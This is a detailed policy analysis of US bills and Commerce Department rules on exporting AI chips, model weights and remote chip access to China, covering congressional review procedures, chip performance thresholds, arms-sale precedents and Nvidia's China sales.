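Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and it lobbied against the provision with White House backing. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final defence act that December. A year later, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the provision, Faisal reported.

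Senator Jim Banks now presents the GAIN AI Act as a partial success. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from his office, describes the bill's core principles as part of the Commerce Department's H200 rule of January 2026. The rule does overlap with the bill, since it makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay any American order. But BIS can repeal that condition in a day, without the act of Congress that repealing the GAIN AI Act would have required.

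### Four versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump approved H200 sales to China. The committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to two, with one member voting present. Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. In June Mast offered an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027 that copied most of the Senate text.

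All three texts would require a licence for any covered chip going to a "country of concern", a group that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The requirement would depend on ownership as well as location, so it would apply to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS could not issue general licences, which let many exporters ship without applying individually. All three would also cancel existing licences for covered chips, including the H200 licences the government granted in May.

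The texts differ most on what Congress could do once it learned of a licence:

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast amendment, June 2026 | Defence bill version, as described by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that BIS must always refuse | None | Restricted chips | Restricted chips | Blackwell-class chips, for at least 18 months |
| Wait before a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
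| Joint resolution to block a licence | Yes | No | Yes | A chance to block; method unpublished |
| Special voting rules | Yes | No | No | Unpublished |
| Freeze on thresholds after a required strategy | 18 months | 24 months | 24 months | Unpublished |

None of the three published texts requires Congress to vote for a licence before BIS can issue it. The approval rule mentioned earlier for H.R. 6875 is not in the bill as Mast introduced it. If Congress did nothing for 30 days, BIS could issue the licence.

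The Senate bill would give Congress notice and time but no new way to object. Mast's amendment restored the joint resolution from the House bill, but not the rules for voting on it. Congress can already pass a law against a particular sale at any time, so a resolution clause adds real power only when it comes with rules that force a vote.

The defence bill version has changed at least once more. In July 2026 Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before floor debate. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news article that the office republished, described the package as shortening the ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. The "two years" is imprecise, because the ban on restricted chips in the introduced Senate bill has no end date, and the 24 months is the period before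 BIS may change which chips count as restricted. If the ban in the new version does expire after 18 months, the president would then regain the power to license Blackwells, which is a much larger change than shortening a ban by six months.

The Senate's defence bill then stalled. Democrats voted against opening debate, objecting to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran, and leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). The House had just passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's text.

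Leaders of the two chambers have since been negotiating the joint version that is meant to include the chip bills. As of 4 December 2026, they expected to release the text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it.

### Three chips, covered or restricted

The bills use the same two measures as the Commerce rules, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of silicon. A data-centre chip is covered if it meets any one of four tests:

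- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2
- a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, a chip-to-chip speed of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two together

Chips already in the main AI chip entries on the Commerce list are also covered, as are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" chips.

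The Senate bill and the Mast amendment also class some covered chips as restricted, and BIS must refuse every licence for these. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The threshold is far lower for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, which are restricted if they meet any of the first three tests for a covered chip.

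Three Nvidia chips show how the tests work. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and the H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Both use the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon, so their densities are 2.9 and 19.4. The common version of the B200, an early Blackwell chip, does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory speed (GB a second) | Result |
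|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, by memory speed alone |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 is 32 points below the performance threshold of 2,400 and about a tenth below the density threshold of 3.2, so only the memory test covers it. The H200 is below both thresholds for restricted chips, 21,000 for performance and 21 for density, so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress. BIS set the same 21,000 threshold in January 2026, and the density threshold is about 8 per cent above the H200's density.

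Under the date test, Nvidia could apply in 2028 to sell China the H200, a design from 2023, but not a new chip with a third of its processing power. A TPP of 5,000 would be enough to restrict the new chip, even though Huawei already sells more powerful chips in China.

The date test is evidently meant to stop companies from designing chips to fit the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. Without it, a company could build a chip that scored 20,900, just under the limit, and give it much faster memory than an H200. Halving a B200 would also bring its score down to 18,000, and the date test would catch that product if Nvidia put it on the market now. But a new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would be covered but not restricted, because the date test leaves out memory speed.

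### What BIS would have to certify

Before approving a licence for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. In the later versions, it would also have to send the proposed licence. The file would include the buyer's name, the number of chips and the licence conditions. It would also have to contain certifications that the sale would not harm American national security, the supply of chips to American users, or the American lead in total computing power.

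The hardest certification for BIS would be that the licence has enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly. BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with any policy in the buyer's country of sharing civilian technology with the armed forces, or any law that makes companies help the security services, both of which China has.

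If the certification requirement is read literally, hardly any large Chinese technology company could meet it, because no official can know what a cloud company's customers will do with its computers in three years. A sceptical administration could therefore treat the requirement as a ban, while one that wanted the sale could sign anyway, since the bills set no penalty for a poorly supported certificate. The Export Control Reform Act, which the bills would amend, also keeps most licensing disputes out of court. In the late 1990s, the president sent Congress thin reports to justify raising the limits on computer exports, and every increase took effect on schedule.

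BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each chip certificate, and the Director of National Intelligence could add a separate assessment if the intelligence agencies disagreed. These provisions would make it harder for officials to sign carelessly, because a committee could later question them about the written record. Under the January 2026 rule, by contrast, exporters do much of the certifying.

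Mast's original bill would have required BIS to certify that all major components, including the fast memory that AI chips need, were plentiful enough to meet all US demand. Nobody could have certified that during a memory shortage. The later texts require only that the sale not harm the supply available to US users.

The committees can already request any licence file from Commerce. The bills would require Commerce to send the files automatically before it decides, and would add a waiting period. BIS predicted that its January rule would bring about 100 more applications a year, so each committee might receive about two files a week. Committee staff could read that many but not investigate them all.

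### One licence on the calendar

Suppose Mast's amendment is law, the administration has met the amendment's other conditions, and BIS decides to license 10,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company. If BIS sends the file to the committees on 1 June 2027, it may issue the licence on 1 July unless Congress has enacted a resolution against the licence by 30 June.

The president would presumably veto the resolution, since the licence comes from the president's own Commerce Department. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress would have to allow for all of them:

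| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 June | Committees receive the file |
| Tuesday 15 June | Both chambers have passed the resolution and sent it to the president |
| Saturday 26 June | Last day for the president's veto |
| Monday 28 to Wednesday 30 June | Both chambers vote to override |
| Thursday 1 July | BIS may issue the licence |

Congress would have two weeks to write a resolution and pass it in both chambers, then three days to override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each. If it sent the resolution to the president on 18 June instead, the president could hold it until 30 June, and Congress would have to override the veto that same day. A later override would still make the resolution law, but BIS could have issued the licence by then, and the law would not bring back chips that had already reached China.

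H.R. 6875 would make the first step easier in the Senate by borrowing the procedure that Congress wrote for arms sales in 1976. If a Senate committee has not acted on a resolution within ten days, any senator can move to take it away from the committee, and limits on debate prevent a filibuster. In the House, however, a resolution would get priority only after the committee reported it, so the committee's chair could let the 30 days run out.

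Mast's amendment has no procedure for forcing a resolution out of a Senate committee or limiting debate on it. A committee chair could ignore the resolution, and if it reached the floor, its supporters would generally need 60 votes to end debate. A resolution with 51 supporters would therefore fail before reaching the president. One with 60 would reach the president but still be seven votes short of overriding a veto.

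The 60-day rule covers files sent between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away for much of the time. A file sent on Friday 9 July 2027 would clear on 8 August, but one sent the next Monday would clear on 10 September. A file sent on 8 September would clear on 8 October, before any file sent in the previous four weeks, so BIS would have little reason to send one between 10 August and 7 September. Satellite exporters faced a similar problem when officials held back notices while Congress was out of session.

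The summer rule lengthens BIS's notice period to 60 days, but a separate clause still gives Congress only 30 days to enact a resolution barring the licence. This mismatch would probably do little harm, since a resolution enacted on day 45 would itself be a law and would bind BIS anyway. The notice period is not extended in December and January, when a recess could take up most of the 30 days. At the end of an even-numbered year, any pending resolution would also lapse when the new Congress began on 3 January.

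A 30-day wait is short compared with the 106 days or more that exporters waited for the first H200 licences after BIS changed its rule. But it would add to that time, and the certification work could add more.

### A strategy with no deadline

The Senate bill and Mast's amendment would require the Secretary of Commerce to send the two committees an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", written with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the White House science office. The strategy does not exist yet. Until 14 days after the committees receive it, BIS would have to refuse every licence application for a covered chip within one business day of receiving it. The ban would apply to the H20 and H200 as well as to Blackwells.

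The texts set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that did not want to sell chips could leave the ban in place indefinitely without announcing a decision. Ordinary delay, like that in the unfinished review of space export controls, could have the same effect, because several departments must agree on the strategy and coordinate it with the intelligence director.

Congress also listed questions that the strategy must answer, including whether China would stop or reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips. The administration's main argument for the H200 sales is that China would, so officials would have to support that claim with evidence or admit that they lacked it. H.R. 6875 gave the assessment of this question to the Director of National Intelligence. The later texts give it to Commerce, the department that approved the sales, and reduce the intelligence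 director to a coordinating role.

The 24-month freeze on thresholds also starts when the strategy arrives. After that, to change the definition of a covered or restricted chip, BIS would need a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee and would have to find that the change did not harm national security. It would also have to update the strategy and consult the congressional committees at least 30 days before the change took effect.

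If Trump's officials delivered the strategy on 1 March 2027, BIS could start approving H200 licences again from 15 March, but it could not raise the 21,000 line until 1 March 2029. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so Trump's officials could raise the line only if they delivered the strategy by 20 January 2027, within weeks of the defence bill becoming law. Under the 18-month freeze in H.R. 6875, they would have had until July 2027.

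By comparison, the computer speed law of 1997 made presidents wait 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60.

The bills set only minimum restrictions, so BIS could still restrict a new product designed to get around their definitions. It could not exempt a chip that the bills cover, even one that had become ordinary.

The bills would loosen one set of controls by letting approved American companies ship covered chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence. A company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and owners based in a country of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company. The exemption would not cover countries under an American arms embargo.

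### Fifty years of arms sale notices

Mast modelled his resolution procedure on the Arms Export Control Act, under which the government has notified Congress of large arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked a sale with a resolution of disapproval.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when Ronald Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia $354 million of missiles. Both chambers voted against the sale by well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, the House by 356 to 62 and the Senate by 73 to 22. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped Stingers from the sale. Opponents had feared that terrorists might obtain these shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

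In 2019 Donald Trump's administration avoided the review period. A senior Democratic senator, Robert Menendez, had been holding up sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency, as the 1976 act allows, and approved 22 sales worth about $8 billion. Congress passed three resolutions against them, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate's attempts to override the vetoes failed, with 45 or 46 votes in favour.

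Supporters of notice reply that its main effect is to make officials change or withdraw proposals they expect Congress to resist, which a count of blocked sales misses. Past arms sales provide good evidence for this. In 1977 Jimmy Carter withdrew a proposal to sell radar aircraft to Iran when it met opposition in Congress, then resubmitted it with extra security conditions. In 1985 Congress passed an ordinary law delaying a large arms sale to Jordan, and Reagan then shelved the sale. In 1986 he gave up the Stingers to save the rest of the sale that included them. The State Department also consults the committees informally before it sends a formal notice, so some proposals never become public.

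That influence depends on presidents preferring to bargain with Congress rather than fight it. The 2019 emergency shows how little notifying Congress achieves when a president won't bargain, and the resolutions had no more practical effect than the hold before them. It is also hard to tell how many bad sales notification prevented, because Congress never voted on proposals that officials abandoned early.

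The chip bills would give Congress more control than the arms procedure does in one respect and less in another. Neither Mast's amendment nor the Senate bill has an emergency exception, so an administration could not skip the 30 days as Pompeo did, and a president could not promise a Chinese leader immediate deliveries as part of a trade deal. But BIS has no custom of clearing licences informally with members of Congress.

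Licence applications are normally secret, but Mast's amendment would allow a resolution to name the buyer and the quantity of chips. A member who introduced one would reveal publicly that, say, Alibaba was buying 10,000 H200s. Nvidia and its customers might dislike that publicity enough to avoid the most sensitive sales, even if the resolution had no chance of passing.

On this record, notice and delay would probably change the terms of some licences and stop very few. A president determined to sell would win nearly every vote on an individual sale, because opponents would need enough votes to override a veto. If the ban on restricted chips became law, a president who wanted to sell Blackwells would instead need Congress to pass a bill, and opponents would only need to block it.

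The ban must first become law, and its best chance is as part of the defence act. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the defence act for fiscal 2021, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A president who objects to a few pages on chips has to reject the whole act. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on the day of Huang's Senate testimony that the president might have to bargain.

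### Supporters and opponents

Mast argues that Congress already reviews sales of missiles and aircraft, and that chips that could run an enemy's weapons deserve the same scrutiny. The comparison is fair on procedure, but most AI chips go to civilian buyers, and missiles have no comparable civilian use. Connor Pfeiffer (2026) of FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, endorsed the Senate bill because it would give Congress more oversight of chip sales.

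Banks and Warren sponsor the same bill for nearly opposite reasons. Banks says it reinforces Trump's policy by writing the current limits into law. Warren has spent a year criticising that policy. At the December hearing she summed up her aim as "Don't send chips to China", along with similar rules for chipmaking equipment and for tracking the chips. This difference has helped the bill, because Republicans can vote for it to support the president and Democrats can vote for it to restrain him.

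The bill as introduced would go further than Banks's description suggests, because it would cancel the H200 licences that Trump's officials granted. It would also ban exports of a new chip with a TPP of 15,000, which BIS can consider licensing under the January rule. Even where the bill matches current policy, as with Blackwells, it would take away the president's power to change that policy during trade talks.

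David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill in January 2026. He publicly agreed with a social media post that called it an attempt by Trump's opponents to undermine the president's authority. That claim explains some of the politics but is a weak argument about who should decide, since Congress holds the power over foreign commerce. The committee that approved the bill 42 to two also had a Republican majority. Sacks's policy argument was the administration's usual case for selling China older chips. It was stronger, because a fixed statutory threshold would prevent officials from adjusting which chips count as old.

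Companies have focused their lobbying on the negotiations. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the provisions. Warren responded by pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. The administration had taken no public position on the bills when they entered the Senate package in July.

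The negotiators' last obstacle inside Congress was getting Tim Scott's approval. He gave his endorsement shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, and Political Wire, quoting Politico, noted that it was the first sign of his support. The bills had been ready since the summer, so the smuggling scandal probably explains their timing better than any new argument about thresholds.

### The Chip Security Act

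A licence rule works only if the chips stay with the buyer named in the licence. Under the Chip Security Act, advanced AI chips sent to other countries would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and the Commerce Department would have to impose that requirement. The act would not take any decisions away from the department. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The amendment would require Commerce to consult experts in hardware security, privacy and export compliance, consider comments from those affected, and report to Congress within 210 days of the law passing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

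Congress would set the duty and leave officials to choose the technology. This suits tracking, which nobody has yet tried on a large scale. If a tracking requirement proved easy to defeat, officials could change it without waiting for a new statute, though they would also be free to choose a weak one.

Three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia adopted this rule voluntarily and could drop it when public attention fades, and the rule applies to only one group of customers. A statutory requirement would also cover other chip makers.

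The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, concerns the foreign machines that make advanced chips, and depends more on allied governments than on the division of power in Washington.

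## Who controls model weights and remote access to chips

The chip bills cover shipments of chips, but a Chinese company can also get American AI by obtaining a copy of a model's weights or by renting chips that stay in someone else's data centre. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and it is unclear how far it applies to either route. The main bills on weights and renting would therefore add to the executive's powers, whereas the chip bills would limit them.

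### Copying a model and renting a chip

A model's weights are a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes about two and a quarter hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer can send a copy to a customer or to its own data centre abroad, or publish the file for anyone to download. A thief can also copy it.

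A licence rule deals mainly with the first case. Thieves don't apply for licences, and the developer may not notice a theft because the original weights stay in place. Developers permanently lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious one is chips, since anyone who has the weights still needs chips to run the model.

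Renting is simpler. The customer opens an account with a cloud company, uploads a program and data, runs them on perhaps a thousand chips in Malaysia, and downloads the result, which may be a newly trained model. The chips never change owner or country. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

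### The control on closed weights

In January 2025, as part of the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the model was less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights. The E stands for technology, so BIS was treating a trained model as technical knowledge, like a blueprint.

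The Trump administration abandoned the weights control with the rest of the diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

BIS removed the entry that controlled model weights and did not replace it, so only general rules apply. A developer needs a licence to send controlled technology to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use the technology to build weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, an American company could probably sell a closed model to an unlisted Chinese buyer without BIS's permission. Companies have good commercial reasons not to hand over their most valuable file, and those reasons are a bigger obstacle for most buyers than the law.

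### The remote access rule of November 2026

The same document created the first control aimed at renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments.

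"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. It takes 758 H200s, or 334 of the common Blackwell chips, to exceed the limit.

At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. A customer just under the limit would need 1,543 days, or 4.2 years, to perform 10^26 operations, even if the chips always ran at their theoretical maximum. Using 8-bit numbers would halve the time. The limit is a serious obstacle to training the largest models in one place. Renting just under it in several unlinked data centres would not help much with training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would help a company that wanted to run a finished model for many users, because that work is easy to split between sites.

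The rule has two gaps. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, because it says they don't pose the same threat. It will also review licences for remote access case by case, so on paper a Chinese company now has a better chance of renting H200s in Malaysia than of owning them there, because owning them still faces a presumption of denial.

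BIS avoided the hardest legal question by regulating the chip and not the rental. Commerce's rules already treat a change in how a chip is used within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data centre in Singapore starts selling large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its operator now needs a licence, even though no hardware has moved.

The rule probably doesn't apply when a Chinese company uses the internet to rent a chip that an American cloud company bought and installed in Virginia, because that chip is never exported. Data centres that were supplying Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat to withhold future chips suggests that BIS is less sure it can punish the rental of chips it has already allowed to be exported. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier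 remote-access arrangements as significant but contestable.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Commerce did not write it alone and may not have written it at all. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The Treasury secretary had also announced the suspension of the affiliates rule. Defenders of executive discretion who cite BIS's technical expertise have to explain why another department was drafting its rules.

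### What two bills would add

Doubts about BIS's legal authority over model weights arose before it tried to control them. In 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Michael McCaul, argued that BIS could stop exports of chips but "doesn't have the clear legal authority" over AI systems. The ENFORCE Act would have amended ECRA to let BIS require licences for exports of covered AI systems and other emerging technologies important to national security. It would also have let BIS regulate what Americans do abroad with such systems. ECRA lets BIS control Americans' activities only in a short list of fields, including nuclear devices, missiles and foreign military intelligence, so it mostly doesn't cover an American who joins an ordinary Chinese AI laboratory.

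The committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Ten days later, BIS released the weights control under its existing powers. That counts against the committee's warning that BIS would have "no way" to respond to a dangerous sale without the bill. But nobody ever had to comply with the control, so no court has ruled on whether BIS had the authority it claimed.

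The Remote Access Security Act has got further, passing the House on 12 January 2026. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the House version and brought it up that day under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That procedure limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) the month before. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the House bill was still there in June, when Lawler offered its text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The Act is not one of the three chip bills that leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill, though they had yet to publish the final text.

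Lawler's amendment, in the copy published by the House Rules Committee, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an American-controlled item over a network from another location. The definition applies only if the Commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Most of the amendment adds "remote access" to existing lists of what ECRA lets officials license, investigate and punish. It also changes "export controls" to "controls" in several places, evidently because the drafters did not think renting a computer was an export.

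The House text covers more than chips, because an "item" under ECRA can be software or technology. A foreign user querying an American company's hosted model might therefore be accessing an item remotely. If so, Commerce could restrict the use of a model without controlling its weights. The Senate version covers only people and organisations from China and other named countries, and only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents basic computing capacity. A Chinese company that sent its data to a managed training service might fall outside it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, recommends expanding the Senate definition.

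| Route | Rule in December 2026 | What the bills would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents chips abroad | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | Power over the rental itself (Remote Access Security Act) |
| Chinese company rents chips in the United States | Probably no licence needed | The same |
| American developer sends closed weights abroad | No specific control, only general rules | Express power to require licences (ENFORCE Act) |
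| Developer publishes weights | Outside the export rules | Nothing that settles the speech question |
| American works in a Chinese AI laboratory | Controlled only in a few fields | Power to set conditions (ENFORCE Act) |

Neither bill would set a threshold or require BIS to control anything. Lawler's amendment would require Commerce to keep one committee in each chamber informed of planned remote access rules, including the risk they address and their economic effect, but it states that the rules do not need the committees' approval.

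Supporters of the bills have a good legal argument. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, points out that ECRA doesn't explicitly address remote access. In the 2026 tariff case, the Supreme Court refused to read an unmentioned power into an old statute. An agency that claimed power over cloud services after nearly two decades of the opposite understanding would invite the same objection. ECRA keeps most such challenges out of court, but a criminal defendant could still raise one. The political argument is weaker for anyone who thinks the executive has been too lenient, because new authority has no effect if officials don't use it.

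### Whether weights are speech

Even if Congress gave clearer authority, the First Amendment might still bar the government from stopping a developer from publishing weights. The amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", so it restricts statutes as much as regulations.

*Bernstein* and *Junger*, the encryption rulings that protected source code, are limited precedents. The *Bernstein* court withdrew its opinion, and *Junger* binds only federal courts in four states and still allows some limits on what code does.

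Weights resemble source code in that researchers publish them to share results, and others study, test and modify them. The main difference is that a programmer chooses each line of source code and another can follow the reasoning, while training sets weights automatically and a list of a trillion numbers means little to a reader. In that respect weights are closer to a compiled program, which a computer runs and few people read. A developer could reply that a model is worth publishing because of what other people learn by using it, and that the law protects many works whose makers did not choose every detail. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

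Timing makes the dispute hard. Courts prefer punishing a developer after publication to requiring permission first, but punishment wouldn't retrieve the files, so a government that feared a particular model would want to act before its release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed officials to review films in advance only if they decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. Under ECRA, by contrast, a company normally appeals a refusal within the Commerce Department.

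Congress, unlike BIS, could write a narrow test for dangerous models, set a short deadline for a decision and let judges review a refusal. Each measure would address the *Bernstein* panel's complaint about officials' discretion. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would be much harder to defend, even in a statute, because size is only a rough guide to danger.

Controls on closed weights raise fewer of these problems because a company that sends a file to one customer under a confidentiality agreement is hardly addressing the public. In January 2025, BIS exempted published weights from its control. The exemption avoided the most contested cases, but it also left out the models that are easiest for a rival to obtain.

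### The 10^26 threshold after two years

Training compute is attractive as a legal criterion because developers can estimate it before a model exists, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must report to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

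The 10^26-operation threshold is outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Even if the weights control had been in force, it would not have required Anthropic to get a licence to send those models' weights abroad.

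Some leading models may still be above the line. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that recent methods make a given amount of computing about three times as effective. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need 10^26, and a second improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25. A customer renting just under the November limit could do that much computing in about 17 months, at the theoretical maximum. The amounts are one commenter's estimates, but the direction matches Kaplan's account.

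Training thresholds become too loose if nobody updates them, because developers need fewer operations over time to reach the same ability. Chip thresholds become too strict, as the computer speed limits of the 1990s did when ordinary machines got faster. If Congress wrote a training threshold of 10^26 operations into law and never updated it, the controls would weaken each year even though Congress had not voted to loosen them.

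Rules based on a different measure would still need updates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that this measure doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. An export rule based on pretraining loss could miss a model that gained its most dangerous skills during reinforcement learning.

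BIS could lower a threshold in a day, so it is the better choice for setting the number. But to set it sensibly, BIS needs to know how much computing developers use, and Kaplan noted that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Officials have had less information since Trump revoked Biden's order. Congress could require developers to report training compute and test results to Commerce confidentially, and could make 10^26 a ceiling on the threshold, so that BIS could lower it but not raise it. BIS's record gives little reason to rely on its speed alone, since it left the weights entry unchanged for 22 months and then deleted it.

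## What chip makers lose and gain under each arrangement

Chip makers bear much of the cost of export controls on hardware, and their financial accounts show what some of the executive branch's decisions since 2022 have cost them. Companies know what they sold and wrote off, but they can only estimate what they would have sold under a different rule, and they have a reason to estimate high.

### Nvidia's sales to China

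In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in China and Hong Kong for $17.1 billion, about 13 per cent of its revenue. That total includes products such as gaming graphics cards, while the table covers only the two AI chips at the centre of the licensing disputes, the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026.

| Quarter ending | AI chip sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | Related write-downs |
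|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the H20 control of 9 April | $44.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion | $0.18 billion recovered by selling H20s elsewhere |
| October 2025 | About $0.05 billion | $57.0 billion | – |
| July 2026 | Under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue | $96.2 billion | $0.4 billion over six months |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | – |
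| January 2027 (forecast) | None assumed | $130 billion | – |

The $4.5 billion write-down covered H20s, and parts ordered for them, that Nvidia no longer expected to sell. Nvidia had first warned of $5.5 billion, but it was able to reuse some materials. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, fell from 75.5 to 71.3 per cent that fiscal year. The H20 write-down equals 2.1 per cent of the year's $215.9 billion in revenue, so it accounts for about half of the fall. AMD wrote off about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025 on the MI308, its chip for China, and reversed about $360 million of that at the end of the year.

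Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover after the government allowed them again in summer 2025. In August the company told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical tensions eased, according to a transcript on AlphaStreet. It sold about $50 million worth. VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, attributes the shortfall to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

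The H200 sold better, but only for one quarter. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article republished by the Lebanese site Ya Libnan, reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had earlier blamed Chinese restrictions for not selling all the H200s its licences covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize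 Export Controls* (2026).

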